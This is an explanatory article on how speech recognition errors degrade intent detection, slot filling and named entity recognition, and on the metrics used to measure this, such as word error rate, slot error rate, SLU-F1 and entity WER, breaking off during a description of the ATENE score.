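# How speech recognition errors affect spoken language understanding and named entity recognition, and how this is measured

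## What are speech recognition, spoken language understanding and entity recognition?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. Spoken language understanding (SLU) extracts meaning from speech in a form that a program can act on. Named entity recognition (NER) marks the names, places, organisations, dates and amounts in a text and labels the type of each. Phone assistants, smart speakers and call-centre software combine these techniques, usually in a pipeline, or cascade, where ASR produces the text and a separate model then interprets it. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue systems, describes this as still the mainstream design for real-world applications, although some language models now take audio directly.

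A weakness of a pipeline is that the interpreting model receives only the recogniser's text, with no indication of which words are wrong.

A user might ask a restaurant service to "book a table in Leicester for three at 13:45". The microphone produces a waveform, which the ASR system turns into the string "book a table in leicester for three at thirteen forty five". The understanding model uses that string to identify the purpose, booking a restaurant, and three details: the city is Leicester, the party size is three, and the time is thirteen forty five. Other code then rewrites the time as 13:45 and looks for a free table.

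### From sound to words

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, describe a common design for the first stage. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, one every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each slice holds at different frequencies. One neural network condenses the slices into a sequence of vectors. A second network writes out the transcript a letter or a word-piece at a time, and the probability of the whole transcript is a product over those pieces:

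P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, X)

Here X is the audio and yᵢ is the i-th piece of text. Each piece depends on both the audio and the text so far, so the recogniser is biased towards familiar word sequences. This is one reason its errors are often real words in plausible places.

The standard measure of those errors is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program aligns the ASR transcript with a clean transcript, meaning a human-made or original text of the same words, and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the two. With N words in the clean transcript,

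WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "book a table in Leicester for three people at noon" and the recogniser returns "book a table in Leicester free people at noon". The recogniser has deleted "for" and substituted "free" for "three", which makes two errors in ten words, so the WER is 2/10, or 20%. The error is realistic. *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) lists "for 3 people" becoming "free people" and "leicester" becoming "lester" among the typical results of running synthetic speech through a recogniser.

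WER can exceed 100% because it counts insertions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word telephone utterance in which the recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 76.9%. WER also depends on how the scorer treats spelling. If the clean transcript has "13:45" and the recogniser writes "thirteen forty five", a naive alignment counts one substitution and two insertions, even though the recogniser made no mistake. Scorers therefore normalise numbers, times, contractions and filler words before counting errors. Even after normalisation, WER weights every word equally, so losing "for" raises it as much as losing "Leicester".

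The error rate depends mostly on who is speaking to whom, and where. Jurafsky and Martin collected figures from around 2023 and 2024 in which good systems got 1.4% of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on meetings and 25.5% on dinner parties with distant microphones. People talking to a machine are easier to transcribe than people talking to each other, because they speak more slowly and simply. Accent and noise also affect the rate.

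### From words to intents, slots and entities

The second stage in the restaurant example did two jobs, intent detection and slot filling. Intent detection chooses the purpose of an utterance from a set of options, such as booking a table or cancelling one. Slot filling finds the details required for that intent. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces this scheme to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program that used "frames", which are forms with blanks for details such as the city and date, to be filled in during the conversation.

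Finding a detail means finding where it starts and stops, and the usual device for this is BIO tagging. Every word gets one tag. B marks the beginning of a stretch of interest, I marks a later word inside the same stretch, and O marks a word outside any. The request then looks like this, with slot tags in the middle column and entity tags on the right:

| Word | Slot tag | Entity tag |
|---|---|---|
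| book | O | O |
| a | O | O |
| table | O | O |
| in | O | O |
| leicester | B-city | B-place |
| for | O | O |
| three | B-party-size | O |
| at | O | O |
| thirteen | B-time | B-time |
| forty | I-time | I-time |
| five | I-time | I-time |

With n types of slot there are 2n + 1 possible tags, so seven here.

Slots and entities are different, although the two columns in the table above are nearly the same. An entity type describes what a thing is in any text, while a slot describes its role in a particular task. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a named entity as roughly anything that a proper name can refer to, and notes that the term is commonly extended to dates, times and prices. In "flights from Boston to San Francisco", an entity recogniser only has to find the two places, but a slot filler must also identify which is the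 origin and which is the destination. Slot values also need not be names. In the table, "three" is a party size but not an entity, though some entity label sets do have a type for bare numbers.

For most of the past decade, the standard tool for this stage has been the encoder model, a pretrained text network such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa. In pretraining, the network learns to predict hidden words in a large body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples labeled for the task. For slots, a small classifier on top of the encoder gives each word a probability for every BIO tag. The same pass can also predict the intent from a marker at the end of the sentence.

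Large language models can be used for spoken language understanding without fine-tuning. In zero-shot prompting, the developer describes the task and the permitted labels in plain words, without worked examples. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of examples. *Can ChatGPT Detect Intent?* (He and Garner, 2023) was an early test of this approach. With clean transcripts, the largest models came close to fine-tuned ones on intents but did worse on slots, and recognition errors reduced their performance. *Spoken Function Calling* (2026), citing tests on MAC-SLU, a benchmark of Chinese in-car commands, reports that more recent models can do well on intents or slots alone when prompted, but that their overall accuracy remains low and well below that of fine-tuned models. It also reports that some popular test sets are too easy to separate good models from middling ones, since even models without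 a large language model exceed 95% overall accuracy on ATIS (spoken questions about flights) and SNIPS (short commands to an assistant). SLURP, a larger and more varied collection with 46 intents, is now the most widely used.

Accuracy, the share of utterances with the right label, is enough for scoring intents. Slots and entities need something else, because a system can miss items and can also invent them. Precision is the share of the system's predictions that are right. Recall is the share of the true items that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

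F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the request is "book a table at Bella Roma in Leicester at 13:45", which contains three entities, and the system marks only Leicester and 13:45. Both predictions are right, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80. If the system also marks "Roma", without "Bella", as the restaurant, the partial name counts as wrong because scorers count whole entities. Precision drops to 2/3, recall stays at 2/3, and F1 falls to 0.67. The system therefore scores lower for marking part of the name than for missing it entirely. Speech recognition errors produce many near misses like this, and how to score them fairly is discussed later.

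### What passes between the two stages

While a recogniser searches for the most probable transcript, it keeps several candidates. The best few, in order, make up an n-best list, which might contain "in leicester for three", "in lester for three" and "in leicester free". A lattice stores far more alternatives in a graph, where each path from start to end is one possible transcript. The simplest kind of lattice, the word confusion network, lines up the alternatives position by position. If one position allows "leicester" or "lester", the next "for" or nothing, and the next "three", "free" or "tree", the network holds 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 transcripts. *Towards Better Understanding of Spontaneous Conversations* (Żelasko, Morzy and colleagues, 2019) shows a small network for the four words "just a nonstop flight" that encodes 46,080 variants.

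An understanding model with access to these alternatives could in principle recover a word missing from the top transcript. However, Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür (2022), in *Revisiting the Boundary between ASR and NLU*, observe that most state-of-the-art models for understanding text accept only one string. They add that an n-best list may help little if its entries are nearly alike, in which case the lattice is the better input.

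An end-to-end model uses a single model to go directly from audio to intents, slots or entities. Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür saw two obstacles to using this approach in products. Speech labelled with meaning is scarce, and the system is hard to debug because it has no readable intermediate output, whereas engineers can inspect and replace each part of a pipeline separately. Language models that accept audio have since revived interest in the single-model approach, and Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025), in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, apply them to slots whose labels never appeared in training. Removing the transcript does not by itself remove the errors. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that one speech model, Ultravox, was nearly indistinguishable in behaviour from a matched pipeline. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted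 Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a speech model identified the right action but replaced "rap" with "rock".

### Why understanding models expect clean text

Search engines developed their language understanding models on typed queries, then applied the same models to spoken ones. Huang and Chen (2019) say in *Learning ASR-Robust Contextualized Embeddings for Spoken Language Understanding* that most earlier work, even on spoken language, had applied its models to manual transcripts. Żelasko and colleagues make the same complaint about language tools in general. They add that a recogniser's output differs from written text even when every word is right, because it typically lacks punctuation, capitals and proper sentence breaks.

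Faruqui (Google Assistant) and Hakkani-Tür (Amazon Alexa) blame a division of labour between two research communities: speech researchers assumed their job ended once the words were right, and language researchers assumed the words would be right. The two groups publish at different conferences. At ACL, a leading venue for language research, the speech track drew at most 3.3% of submissions in 2018 and 1.8% in 2020. As an example of the result, they give the command "stair light on", which Google's cloud recogniser transcribed as "sterilite on". An understanding model can't recover the original command from this transcript unless it has learned that this recogniser makes this mistake.

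The article concludes that research on understanding should treat recognition errors as part of its problem and use test sets that start from speech, and that recognisers should learn from failures of understanding. It supports this with argument, not an experiment. Better recognisers have nearly removed the problem on audiobooks, but it is less convincing that they will do so everywhere, since error rates are 11% on meetings and more than double that at a noisy dinner table. Even when the average error rate is low, the one wrong word may be the name of the city. A stronger objection is that speech test sets are hard to build. Real requests to home assistants contain personal information, which makes them difficult to collect and share, and the companies that hold such recordings do not publish them. Synthetic speech avoids the privacy problem but lacks the variety of natural talk.

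### The robustness gap

To measure how much recognition errors lower a model's score, researchers test it twice on the same utterances, once with clean transcripts and once with ASR transcripts. The first score minus the second is the robustness gap. Huang and Chen did this for intent detection with two models, both trained on clean text. One used a fixed vector for each word, and the other used ELMo, a forerunner of BERT that changes a word's vector with its context. The ATIS audio came from real speakers, and the recogniser's WER was about 16%. The SNIPS audio was synthetic, and the WER was about 46%, far higher than a current system would produce.

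| Test set | Model | Clean accuracy | ASR accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | Fixed vectors | 93.60 | 90.35 | 3.25 |
| ATIS | ELMo | 96.65 | 93.27 | 3.38 |
| SNIPS | Fixed vectors | 96.29 | 72.70 | 23.59 |
| SNIPS | ELMo | 96.29 | 77.86 | 18.43 |

On SNIPS, the two models tie on clean text but differ by five points on ASR text, a difference that tests on clean transcripts could not have revealed. On ATIS, ELMo is three points better on both kinds of text, and the gap between clean and ASR scores is the same for both models to within about one utterance in the test set of 893.

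A small gap between a model's scores on clean and noisy text doesn't prove that the model is good. A program that answers "book restaurant" to everything has a gap of zero. Liu and colleagues tested models on simulated speech errors in Frames, a set of travel-booking dialogues. F1 dropped from 78.82 to 70.31 for BERT and from 80.61 to 70.88 for ToD-BERT, a version with extra pretraining on dialogues. BERT had the smaller gap, 8.5 points against 9.7, but still scored slightly lower on the noisy text. A weaker model can also have a larger gap. MILU, an older model without BERT's pretraining, started lower than either, at 74.15, and lost 12.6 points.

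A weaker language model can lose fewer points to recognition errors without being any more robust. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) found that language models of quite different ability lost a similar proportion of their score to recognition errors when answering spoken questions. If two models each lose a tenth, a model scoring 90 falls 9 points to 81, while one scoring 60 falls only 6 points to 54.

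The score on ASR transcripts is the one to use when choosing between models. The gap between that score and the score on perfect transcripts measures how much accuracy a perfect recogniser would recover. On SNIPS, ELMo got 22.1% of intents wrong when given ASR transcripts. Perfect transcripts would have cut that by 18.4 percentage points to 3.7%, and only a better understanding model could fix the remaining errors.

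## How does a misrecognised word lead to a wrong intent, slot or entity?

Feng, Cai and colleagues (2021) distinguish four kinds of recognition error in *ASR-GLUE*, a benchmark built from recordings of people reading test sentences aloud. Similar-sound errors replace a word with one that sounds like it. Liaison errors happen when neighbouring words run together in speech and the recogniser misses the boundary between them. The other two are the insertions and deletions that WER counts. Liu and colleagues also list spoken numbers, where the recogniser writes a time or price in words but the training data has it in digits. Lost capitals and punctuation also cause problems.

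| Kind of error | Intended text | ASR transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sounds | Leicester | lester |
| Similar sounds | couldn't lift his son | couldn't lived his son |
| Liaison | for 3 people | free people |
| Liaison | stand for | Stanford |
| Insertion | this afternoon | this after afternoon |
| Deletion | bicycle parked on floor | bicycle floor |
| Spoken number | 13:45 | thirteen forty five |
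| Lost capitals | I like Her | i like her |

Similar sounds were the most common kind of error in ASR-GLUE, and substitutions are also the most common errors in ordinary conversation. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, on five-minute extracts from thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. The recordings were clear, yet about a tenth of the transcribed content was wrong. Of the 1,341 errors, 59% were substitutions, 37% deletions and 4% insertions. An ordinary WER count would show more insertions, because the researchers treated a garbled phrase as a single substitution. For example, they counted one error when "summer's" became "some of us", but a WER scorer would count three.

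A recogniser can transcribe the same word correctly at one point and wrongly at another. CrisperWhisper got "Leicester" right 8 times out of 13, and otherwise wrote "less time", "less to" or "let's". Żelasko and colleagues say every recogniser makes both systematic and random errors, which limits what a fixed list of corrections could do.

The last row of the table comes from *Improving Named Entity Recognition in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Nguyen and Yu, 2021). In the reply "i like her", "her" means the 2013 film *Her* if the chatbot has just asked for the user's favourite science-fiction film, but it is a pronoun after most other questions. A capital letter would distinguish the two, but the study's transcripts were all in lower case. Around 2000, *Information Extraction from Broadcast News* had already listed missing punctuation, capitals and numerals among the difficulties of finding names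 in speech. Many current recognisers do add punctuation, but not reliably. For example, CrisperWhisper put a question mark in the middle of one speaker's sentence.

### Three routes to failure

A recognition error can damage an extracted detail by changing the value itself, changing the nearby words that signal what the value is, or shifting the value's boundaries. The table below shows one error of each type in the earlier restaurant request, "book a table in leicester for three at thirteen forty five". The tags after each error are invented but plausible.

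| Clean word | Correct tag | "leicester" becomes "lester" | "at" becomes "add" | "at" disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | O | O | O | O |
| leicester | B-city | B-city | B-city | B-city |
| for | O | O | O | O |
| three | B-party-size | B-party-size | B-party-size | B-time |
| at | O | O | O | (no word) |
| thirteen | B-time | B-time | O | I-time |
| forty | I-time | I-time | O | I-time |
| five | I-time | I-time | O | I-time |

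If the recogniser writes "Leicester" as "lester", every tag is correct but the booking still fails, because the software searches for a city called Lester. The two names sound identical, so even with perfect audio the recogniser would need context or a list of cities to tell them apart.

When "at" is misrecognised as "add", the words of the time are still correct, but the word that normally introduces a time is missing. A tagger that relies on that word leaves the time unmarked.

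When the recogniser drops "at", two numbers from different slots end up side by side. The tagger merges them into one meaningless time and loses the party size. Insertions can also move an entity boundary. In one of Harrington and colleagues' recordings, "York" became "New York".

Liu and colleagues compare the output of four models, all trained on clean text, for one misrecognised request. The request is for a train from Leicester that arrives in Cambridge by 13:45, and the simulated recogniser returns "lester" and "thirteen forty five". BERT finds all three details. GPT-2, an early generative language model, misses "lester", and MILU finds only Cambridge. CopyNet, which generates its answer partly by copying words from the input, gives the destination as "cambridge forty". One example can't rank the models, but it shows that the same transcript can lead to different failures. BERT's success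 is also limited, because the test's answer key had been changed to "lester" to match the transcript.

Misrecognising a word outside any slot can also create a false slot. In a recording of a real user, the recogniser turned "please" into "police" just after the station name Bishops Stortford, and MILU returned "police" as a second destination.

In *Chinese Spoken Named Entity Recognition in Real-world Scenarios*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish errors inside an entity from errors elsewhere in the sentence. In their example, "Beijing is the most famous city in China" is transcribed with "north pole" in place of "Beijing" and "motto" in place of "most famous". They argue that the tagging stage cannot recover "Beijing", because the name is no longer in the text, but that a tagger with the right training could still find "China" despite the errors around it. This is correct for a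 tagger that receives only one transcript, but an n-best list or a list of likely place names might make it possible to recover some corrupted values.

Errors can also spread from the intent to the slots. The encoder models that Liu and colleagues tested first choose a domain and an intent, then add both as markers at the front of the sentence before tagging its slots. A wrong intent therefore gives the tagger misleading information. Predicting the domain, intent and slots in one step avoids this, but the results were mixed. Averaged over four kinds of altered text, including simulated speech errors, the one-step design reduced MILU's drop in score from 7.1 points to 2.6 but increased BERT's from 6.5 to 8.6. MILU's smaller drop was not an improvement, because the one-step design lowered its scores on both the clean and the altered text.

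### Unfamiliar fragments and familiar words

Encoder models may split a word into fragments. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments, and it splits any other word into fragments from that vocabulary. Nguyen and Yu give the example of a correctly recognised word, "interstellar", which becomes "inter" and "stellar". A misrecognised word that is not in the vocabulary is split in the same way. A common word has its own vector, which pretraining has adjusted over many sentences. An invented string such as "camtwoh", which a recogniser produced in one of the meetings discussed below, has no vector of its own, so the model has to represent it using fragments that mostly occurred in unrelated words. These fragments carry little information about whether the whole string is a place, a product or a verb. The tag then depends heavily on the surrounding words, which may also be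 misrecognised.

Nguyen and Yu also show how much taggers depend on familiar names. They tested BERT on two sets of chatbot conversations. F1 was 67.3 on the set where about 47% of the distinct names had appeared in the training data, and 59.2 on the set where only 14% had. An older tagger without BERT's pretraining dropped from 62.8 to 48.0. Recognition errors didn't cause the unfamiliar names in these tests, but they can have the same effect by turning a name from the training data into a string that never appeared there.

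Fragments can't be the whole explanation, though, because many misrecognised names turn into common words. Both words in "less time" are familiar, but a tagger has difficulty because neither indicates a city.

Errors that are common words also get past a spelling checker, which only checks whether each word exists. Harrington and colleagues judged that 88.5% of the substitutions changed the meaning, yet about half still made sense in context. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". In 26.5% of cases, the wrong words fitted the sentence, sounded like the right ones and changed the meaning. The place name Barnoldswick became "battles were considered", and a spelling checker might well accept all three words and flag the correct name.

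People miss such errors too. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the participants corrected the misrecognised place names and pronouns. The researchers, who have phonetic training, also overlooked several errors in their first rounds of checking.

Recognisers that build text from word fragments can produce errors that are not real words, such as "camtwoh". A spelling checker could flag these, but it would still need the right term to correct them.

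### Why names, numbers and jargon go wrong most often

Recognisers favour familiar word sequences, so a rare word needs clearer audio than a common one. Pusateri, Walia and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Correction of Named Entity Speech Recognition Errors*, attribute errors on names partly to the rarity of those names in the recogniser's training data. They generated spoken music requests with synthetic voices and grouped them by the popularity of the artist or title. As expected, WER rose as popularity fell, but only modestly, from 6.98% for the most popular group to 7.68% for the middle group and 7.98% for the least popular. WER also counts the easy words in each request, such as "play", which may hide a larger difference on the names.

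Numbers, by contrast, are hard to recognise because the words around them usually do little to narrow them down. "A table for two" and "a table for three" are both ordinary requests, so the recogniser has to rely on the sound alone to tell them apart. Technical terms have both problems, since they are rare and often consist of letters with similar-sounding names.

Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, studied which kinds of word current recognisers get wrong in meetings. They used language models to write 570 hours of meetings at fictional organisations and synthetic voices to speak them, so they had an exact script to compare with each transcript. For a system built on OpenAI's models, about two thirds of the extracted differences between script and transcript involved named entities, numbers and dates, or technical terms (including acronyms and compounds). The rest involved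 filler words, function words such as "the" and "of", and other common words.

In one meeting about payment software, "PACS.008", a type of bank message, was transcribed as "PAX eight", and the related "CAMT.054" as "CAMTWOH five four". In another meeting, the supplier "Sonitec" became "Sony Tech", and a language model repeated the mistake in its summary of the transcript. An action item about an "Arc enclosure" became one about an "odd enclosure" and was assigned to a "Ryan" who was not in the meeting.

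The two-thirds figure describes the make-up of the errors, not the chance that a particular name or number will be wrong. The same study also reports how many numbers and technical terms each system recovered, which is closer to that chance. The OpenAI system had a WER of 16.2% but recovered only 68% of the numbers and 68% of the technical terms. A system built on Google's Gemini models had a WER of 9.9% and recovered 96% of the numbers but only 81% of the technical terms. Both systems therefore had difficulty with technical terms, but only the OpenAI system had difficulty with numbers. Some of the numbers counted as missing may have been transcribed in another format, such as words instead of digits.

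Proper nouns account for a smaller share of errors in real conversation. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, they made up only 7.4% of substitutions, while pronouns were the largest class at 17.3%. This is partly because the speakers were two young men discussing their hobbies, which involves fewer product codes than a payments team's meeting. Another likely reason is that real speakers often reduce a pronoun to a single weak vowel, whereas synthetic voices tend to speak more evenly. OSynth is the better guide to errors in technical meetings, but its proportions should not be applied to casual talk. Even in the casual recordings, "Leicester" was misrecognised 5 times out of 13 (38%), compared with an overall error rate of about 10%.

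### Why intents survive better than slot values

Several words in a request usually point to the same intent, but a speaker normally gives each slot value only once. If the recogniser misses "book" in "book a restaurant table in Leicester", "restaurant" and "table" still suggest the right intent. If it misses "Leicester", nothing else in the request identifies the city.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the recogniser gets each word right with probability 0.9. A three-word value such as "thirteen forty five" survives intact with probability

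0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 0.73. Now suppose that an intent also has three words pointing to it, and that any one of them is enough. The intent is lost only if all three are wrong, so it survives with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. If the model needs two of the three, the figure is still 0.972. Longer requests make the contrast sharper. The restaurant request has five words inside its slot values (the city, the party size and the three words of the time), and the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

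In MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about travel and local services, Liu and colleagues' simulated recogniser changed 14.5% of the words but 40.8% of the slot values. Some of the changed values are probably times written out in words, which differ in text but not in meaning. The comparison doesn't directly measure the effect on intents, so it supports only half of the argument, that values are more vulnerable to errors than the average word.

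Names are wrong more often than other words, so 0.9 is too high for many slot values. The arithmetic gives every word the same chance of being wrong. It also treats errors in neighbouring words as independent, when in practice they cluster. Harrington and colleagues report that a recogniser transcribed "he's getting towards his thirties" as "it's going to all just us that" and in one place dropped eleven consecutive seconds of speech, about 50 words.

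When recognition errors cluster, a multi-word value is more likely to survive and an intent is less likely to. In the extreme case, words succeed or fail in whole blocks of three, with the same average error rate of one word in ten. A three-word value that fills one block then survives with probability 0.9, up from 0.73 with independent errors, because its errors all arrive together. An intent whose three signal words fill one block also survives with probability 0.9, down from 0.999, because a single burst removes them all. Real speech lies between independent errors and this extreme. Intents therefore have the largest advantage when their signal words are spread across the sentence, and a smaller one when a burst of noise can cover the whole command.

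Some intents depend on a single word. "Turn the light on" and "turn the light off" differ in one short word, and losing "don't" from "don't book the table" reverses the request. Short commands to a smart speaker can therefore be as vulnerable to recognition errors as slot values, even if longer requests are not.

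## How is robustness to recognition errors measured?

A robustness score means little unless the reader knows whether the model's output was compared with what the user said or with what the recogniser transcribed. Suppose a user asks for a table in Leicester, the recogniser writes "lester", and the model tags "lester" as the city. The slot is wrong when scored against the user's words, because the value should have been Leicester, but right when scored against the transcript, because the model put the correct tag on the word it received.

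### What was said or what was transcribed

Galibert, Rosset and colleagues (2011), in *Structured and Extended Named Entity Evaluation in Automatic Speech Transcriptions*, considered two ways to score entity recognition while planning a test on French broadcasts. Scoring against the entities in the ASR transcript is fairer to the tagger, because it isn't penalised for names that speech recognition lost or invented. But someone then has to annotate the ASR transcript as an independent document, and annotators can disagree at length over passages that make no sense. The organisers instead took the reference entities from the clean transcript, because they reasoned that the end user cares only about the final result.

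That choice also allows a model to get credit for correcting a recognition error. If a system receives "lester" and returns "Leicester", it has done what the user wanted, but scoring it against a key that contains "lester" would count the answer as wrong.

Both rules are valid. Scoring against what was transcribed tests the understanding model alone, while scoring against what was said tests the whole pipeline. The first kind of score is misleading when read as a measure of the whole pipeline. Liu and colleagues, for instance, changed their answer key to the transcribed "lester", so the gaps they report exclude the harm done by corrupted values, which may be most of the harm for a booking service.

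In *Named Entity Scoring for Speech Input*, Burger, Palmer and Hirschman (1998) give each entity separate marks for type, extent (where it starts and stops) and content (whether the words are right). "Lester" tagged as a city gets two marks out of three. They had in mind searches of radio and television recordings, where a listener can replay the passage containing a name even if the recogniser misspelled it. For one system, whose recogniser got 80% of the words right, F1 was 0.71 when extent and content had to be right together, and 0.76 when they counted separately and a boundary next to a misrecognised word could be one word off.

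The most lenient score, Label-F1, compares only the entity labels and ignores the words. *Token-level Sequence Labeling for Spoken Language Understanding using Compositional End-to-End Models* (2022) reports it alongside stricter scores. Label-F1 can show whether a system detected that the speaker named a city, but not whether it identified the right city.

### Lining up the two texts

Scoring entities in an ASR transcript against what was said requires matching the words of that transcript to each entity in the clean transcript. Comparing word positions doesn't work, because one inserted word near the start shifts everything after it, and every later entity would be marked wrong.

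The alignment used for WER can also match reference words to recognized words, but it pairs them one to one. Burger and colleagues give a radio example in which "at the New York desk I'm Philip Boroff Mississippi Republican" became "at the Newark bask on film forum misses the Republican". Both versions have ten words, so the alignment pairs "York" with "bask" and "Mississippi" with "the". An alignment that compares sounds can match "New York" to "Newark" as a unit, but it also makes mistakes. In another recording, "Ottawa" became "lot of what", and the phonetic alignment did not match the two.

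One scoring method allows small boundary differences next to misrecognised words. In a test where the recogniser got only 47% of the words right, F1 was 0.42 with one-to-one alignment and 0.43 with phonetic alignment when boundaries could be off by one word. When they could be off by three words, F1 was 0.45 with both. The alignment method therefore affected F1 less than the boundary tolerance did in this test.

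Galibert and colleagues used time to locate entities in the ASR transcript instead. Forced alignment, in which a recogniser is given the correct text, finds when the speaker said each word. The scorer then looks for word boundaries in the ASR transcript near each entity's start and end times. Where several are close enough, it uses whichever gives the system the best score. In one recording, the recogniser transcribed the actor Benoît Magimel's name as "Benoît magie mais", roughly "Benoît magic but". The scorer would accept a surname ending after "magie", after "mais" or after the next word.

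The method takes its list of entities from what was said but never checks their spelling. A system that tagged "magie mais" as the surname would therefore have received a perfect score, although nobody could use it to find the actor, and "lester" would pass too. Sometimes two entities are matched to the same word because the recogniser merged or dropped other words. The scorer then deletes one of the two entities arbitrarily, which the organisers thought rare enough to ignore.

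Conversations are harder to align than broadcasts. In *WER is Unaware*, a study of calls between doctors and patients, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) describe how three alignment methods fail. Timestamps drift, so neighbouring turns get swapped. Edit distance becomes unstable when the recogniser breaks sentences in different places. Comparing meanings with sentence vectors confuses short replies such as "yes" and "okay". They used a language model for the alignment, corrected its output with fixed rules, and checked every pair in their annotated sample by hand. The hand check is worth copying because a misaligned entity is indistinguishable from a model error in the final score.

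### Counting slot errors

A slightly longer request shows how much the measures differ. The user says "book a table in leicester for three at thirteen forty five please", and the recogniser returns "book a table in lester for free at thirteen forty five police". Suppose the model's output is as follows.

| What was said | What the model returned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| city: leicester | city: lester | Substitution |
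| party size: three | nothing | Deletion |
| time: thirteen forty five | time: thirteen forty five | Correct |
| nothing | restaurant: police | Insertion |

Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (1999), in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, proposed the slot error rate, which applies the WER formula to slots:

slot error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I now count substituted, missed and false slots, and N is the number of slots in the clean transcript. In this example, the rate is 3/3, or 100%. Like WER, it can exceed 100%, because a system that misses every slot scores 100% and one that also outputs false slots should score worse.

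The same output scores much better under the other scoring rule. "Lester" now counts as correct, and the party size is removed from the key because "free" is not a number. The slot error rate is 50%, which is one false slot divided by two true ones.

Makhoul and colleagues designed the measure because they thought F1 too flattering. In the example, precision and recall are both 1/3, so F1 is 0.33 and its shortfall from 1 is 67%, not 100%. With C as the number of correct slots, the reason is visible in the algebra:

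1 − F1 = (S + (D + I)/2) / (C + S + (D + I)/2)

Missed and false slots carry half the weight of substitutions. On three extraction tasks from the 1990s, the shortfall in F1 came out about 30% below the slot error rate. The complaint is fair if every error costs the user the same. But a substituted city is arguably two errors, since the user lacks the right city and has a wrong one, and then F1's weighting is the more sensible. (Szymański and colleagues have a separate objection to F1 on speech, which belongs with the results on named entities.)

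Both measures give "lester" no more credit than "London". *SLURP* (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the SLURP collection of home-assistant commands, also introduced SLU-F1, a score that gives partial credit for near misses. The scorer pairs each predicted slot with a true slot of the same label, choosing the one with the closest value if there are several. Each pair adds 1 to the true positives and adds the distance between its two values, usually from 0 to 1, to both the false positives and the false negatives. Each unpaired prediction adds 1 to the false positives, and each unpaired true slot adds 1 to the false negatives.

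The scorer does this twice, once using the WER of the value and once using the number of character edits divided by the length. For example, changing "leicester" to "lester" takes three deletions in nine letters, a distance of 0.33. The scorer then adds the two sets of counts and computes SLU-F1 from the totals.

| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word distance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
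| Character distance | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| Sum (SLU-F1) | 4 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.55 |

So one output has an exact F1 of 0.33, an SLU-F1 of 0.55 and, if only the labels count, an F1 of 0.67.

Partial credit makes sense when a later stage can repair the value, for example by looking up "lester" in a list of cities, but less so when the wrong value is itself valid. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" transcribed as "depart at fifty". If the departure time is the only slot, the SLU-F1 score is 0.58, even though the traveller gets the wrong time.

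SLU-F1 also makes it easy to miscalculate a robustness gap. One of the SLURP pipelines had an exact F1 of 78.2 on clean transcripts and 62.7 on ASR transcripts, a gap of 15.5 points. Its SLU-F1 on ASR transcripts was 69.5. Subtracting that from the clean exact F1 gives 8.7, which is not a valid gap because the two scores are calculated differently. The choice of metric mattered less for ranking systems, since exact F1 and SLU-F1 put the six pipelines in the same order.

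### Judging a recogniser by its transcript

A developer choosing between recognisers may want to predict from the transcripts alone how much each one's errors will harm understanding. WER is the usual predictor. In the restaurant request it is 3/12, or 25%.

Entity WER refines WER by counting only the errors inside entities. *Generating Task-Pertinent sorted Error Lists for Speech Recognition* (Galibert, Ben Jannet and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions inside entities, divided by the number of entity words in the clean transcript. If slots count as entities, the request has five such words ("leicester", "three" and the three words of the time). Two are wrong, so the entity WER is 40%. This is closer to the user's experience, but it leaves out the change from "please" to "police", which lies outside every entity and produced the false restaurant.

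In the French broadcast evaluation, one recogniser had a WER of 21.0% and another 21.6%, yet all three entity systems made fewer errors on the second recogniser's transcripts. The breakdown by programme type explains why. On news, the first recogniser had lower WER and lower entity error. On talk shows and debates, the second recogniser's WER was only 0.35 points lower, but the slot error rate on its transcripts was 7 to 10 points lower. Within each programme type, the recogniser with the lower WER also had the lower entity error, but the size of the WER difference barely indicated the size of the entity error difference.

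Ben Jannet, Galibert and colleagues (2015), in *How to evaluate ASR output for named entity recognition?*, tried to measure that directly. Their score, ATENE, relies on a simple classifier trained on clean, labelled text. At any position in a text, the classifier gives a probability to each entity type and to "not an entity". Its margin is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one:

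M = P(correct label) − max P(wrong label)

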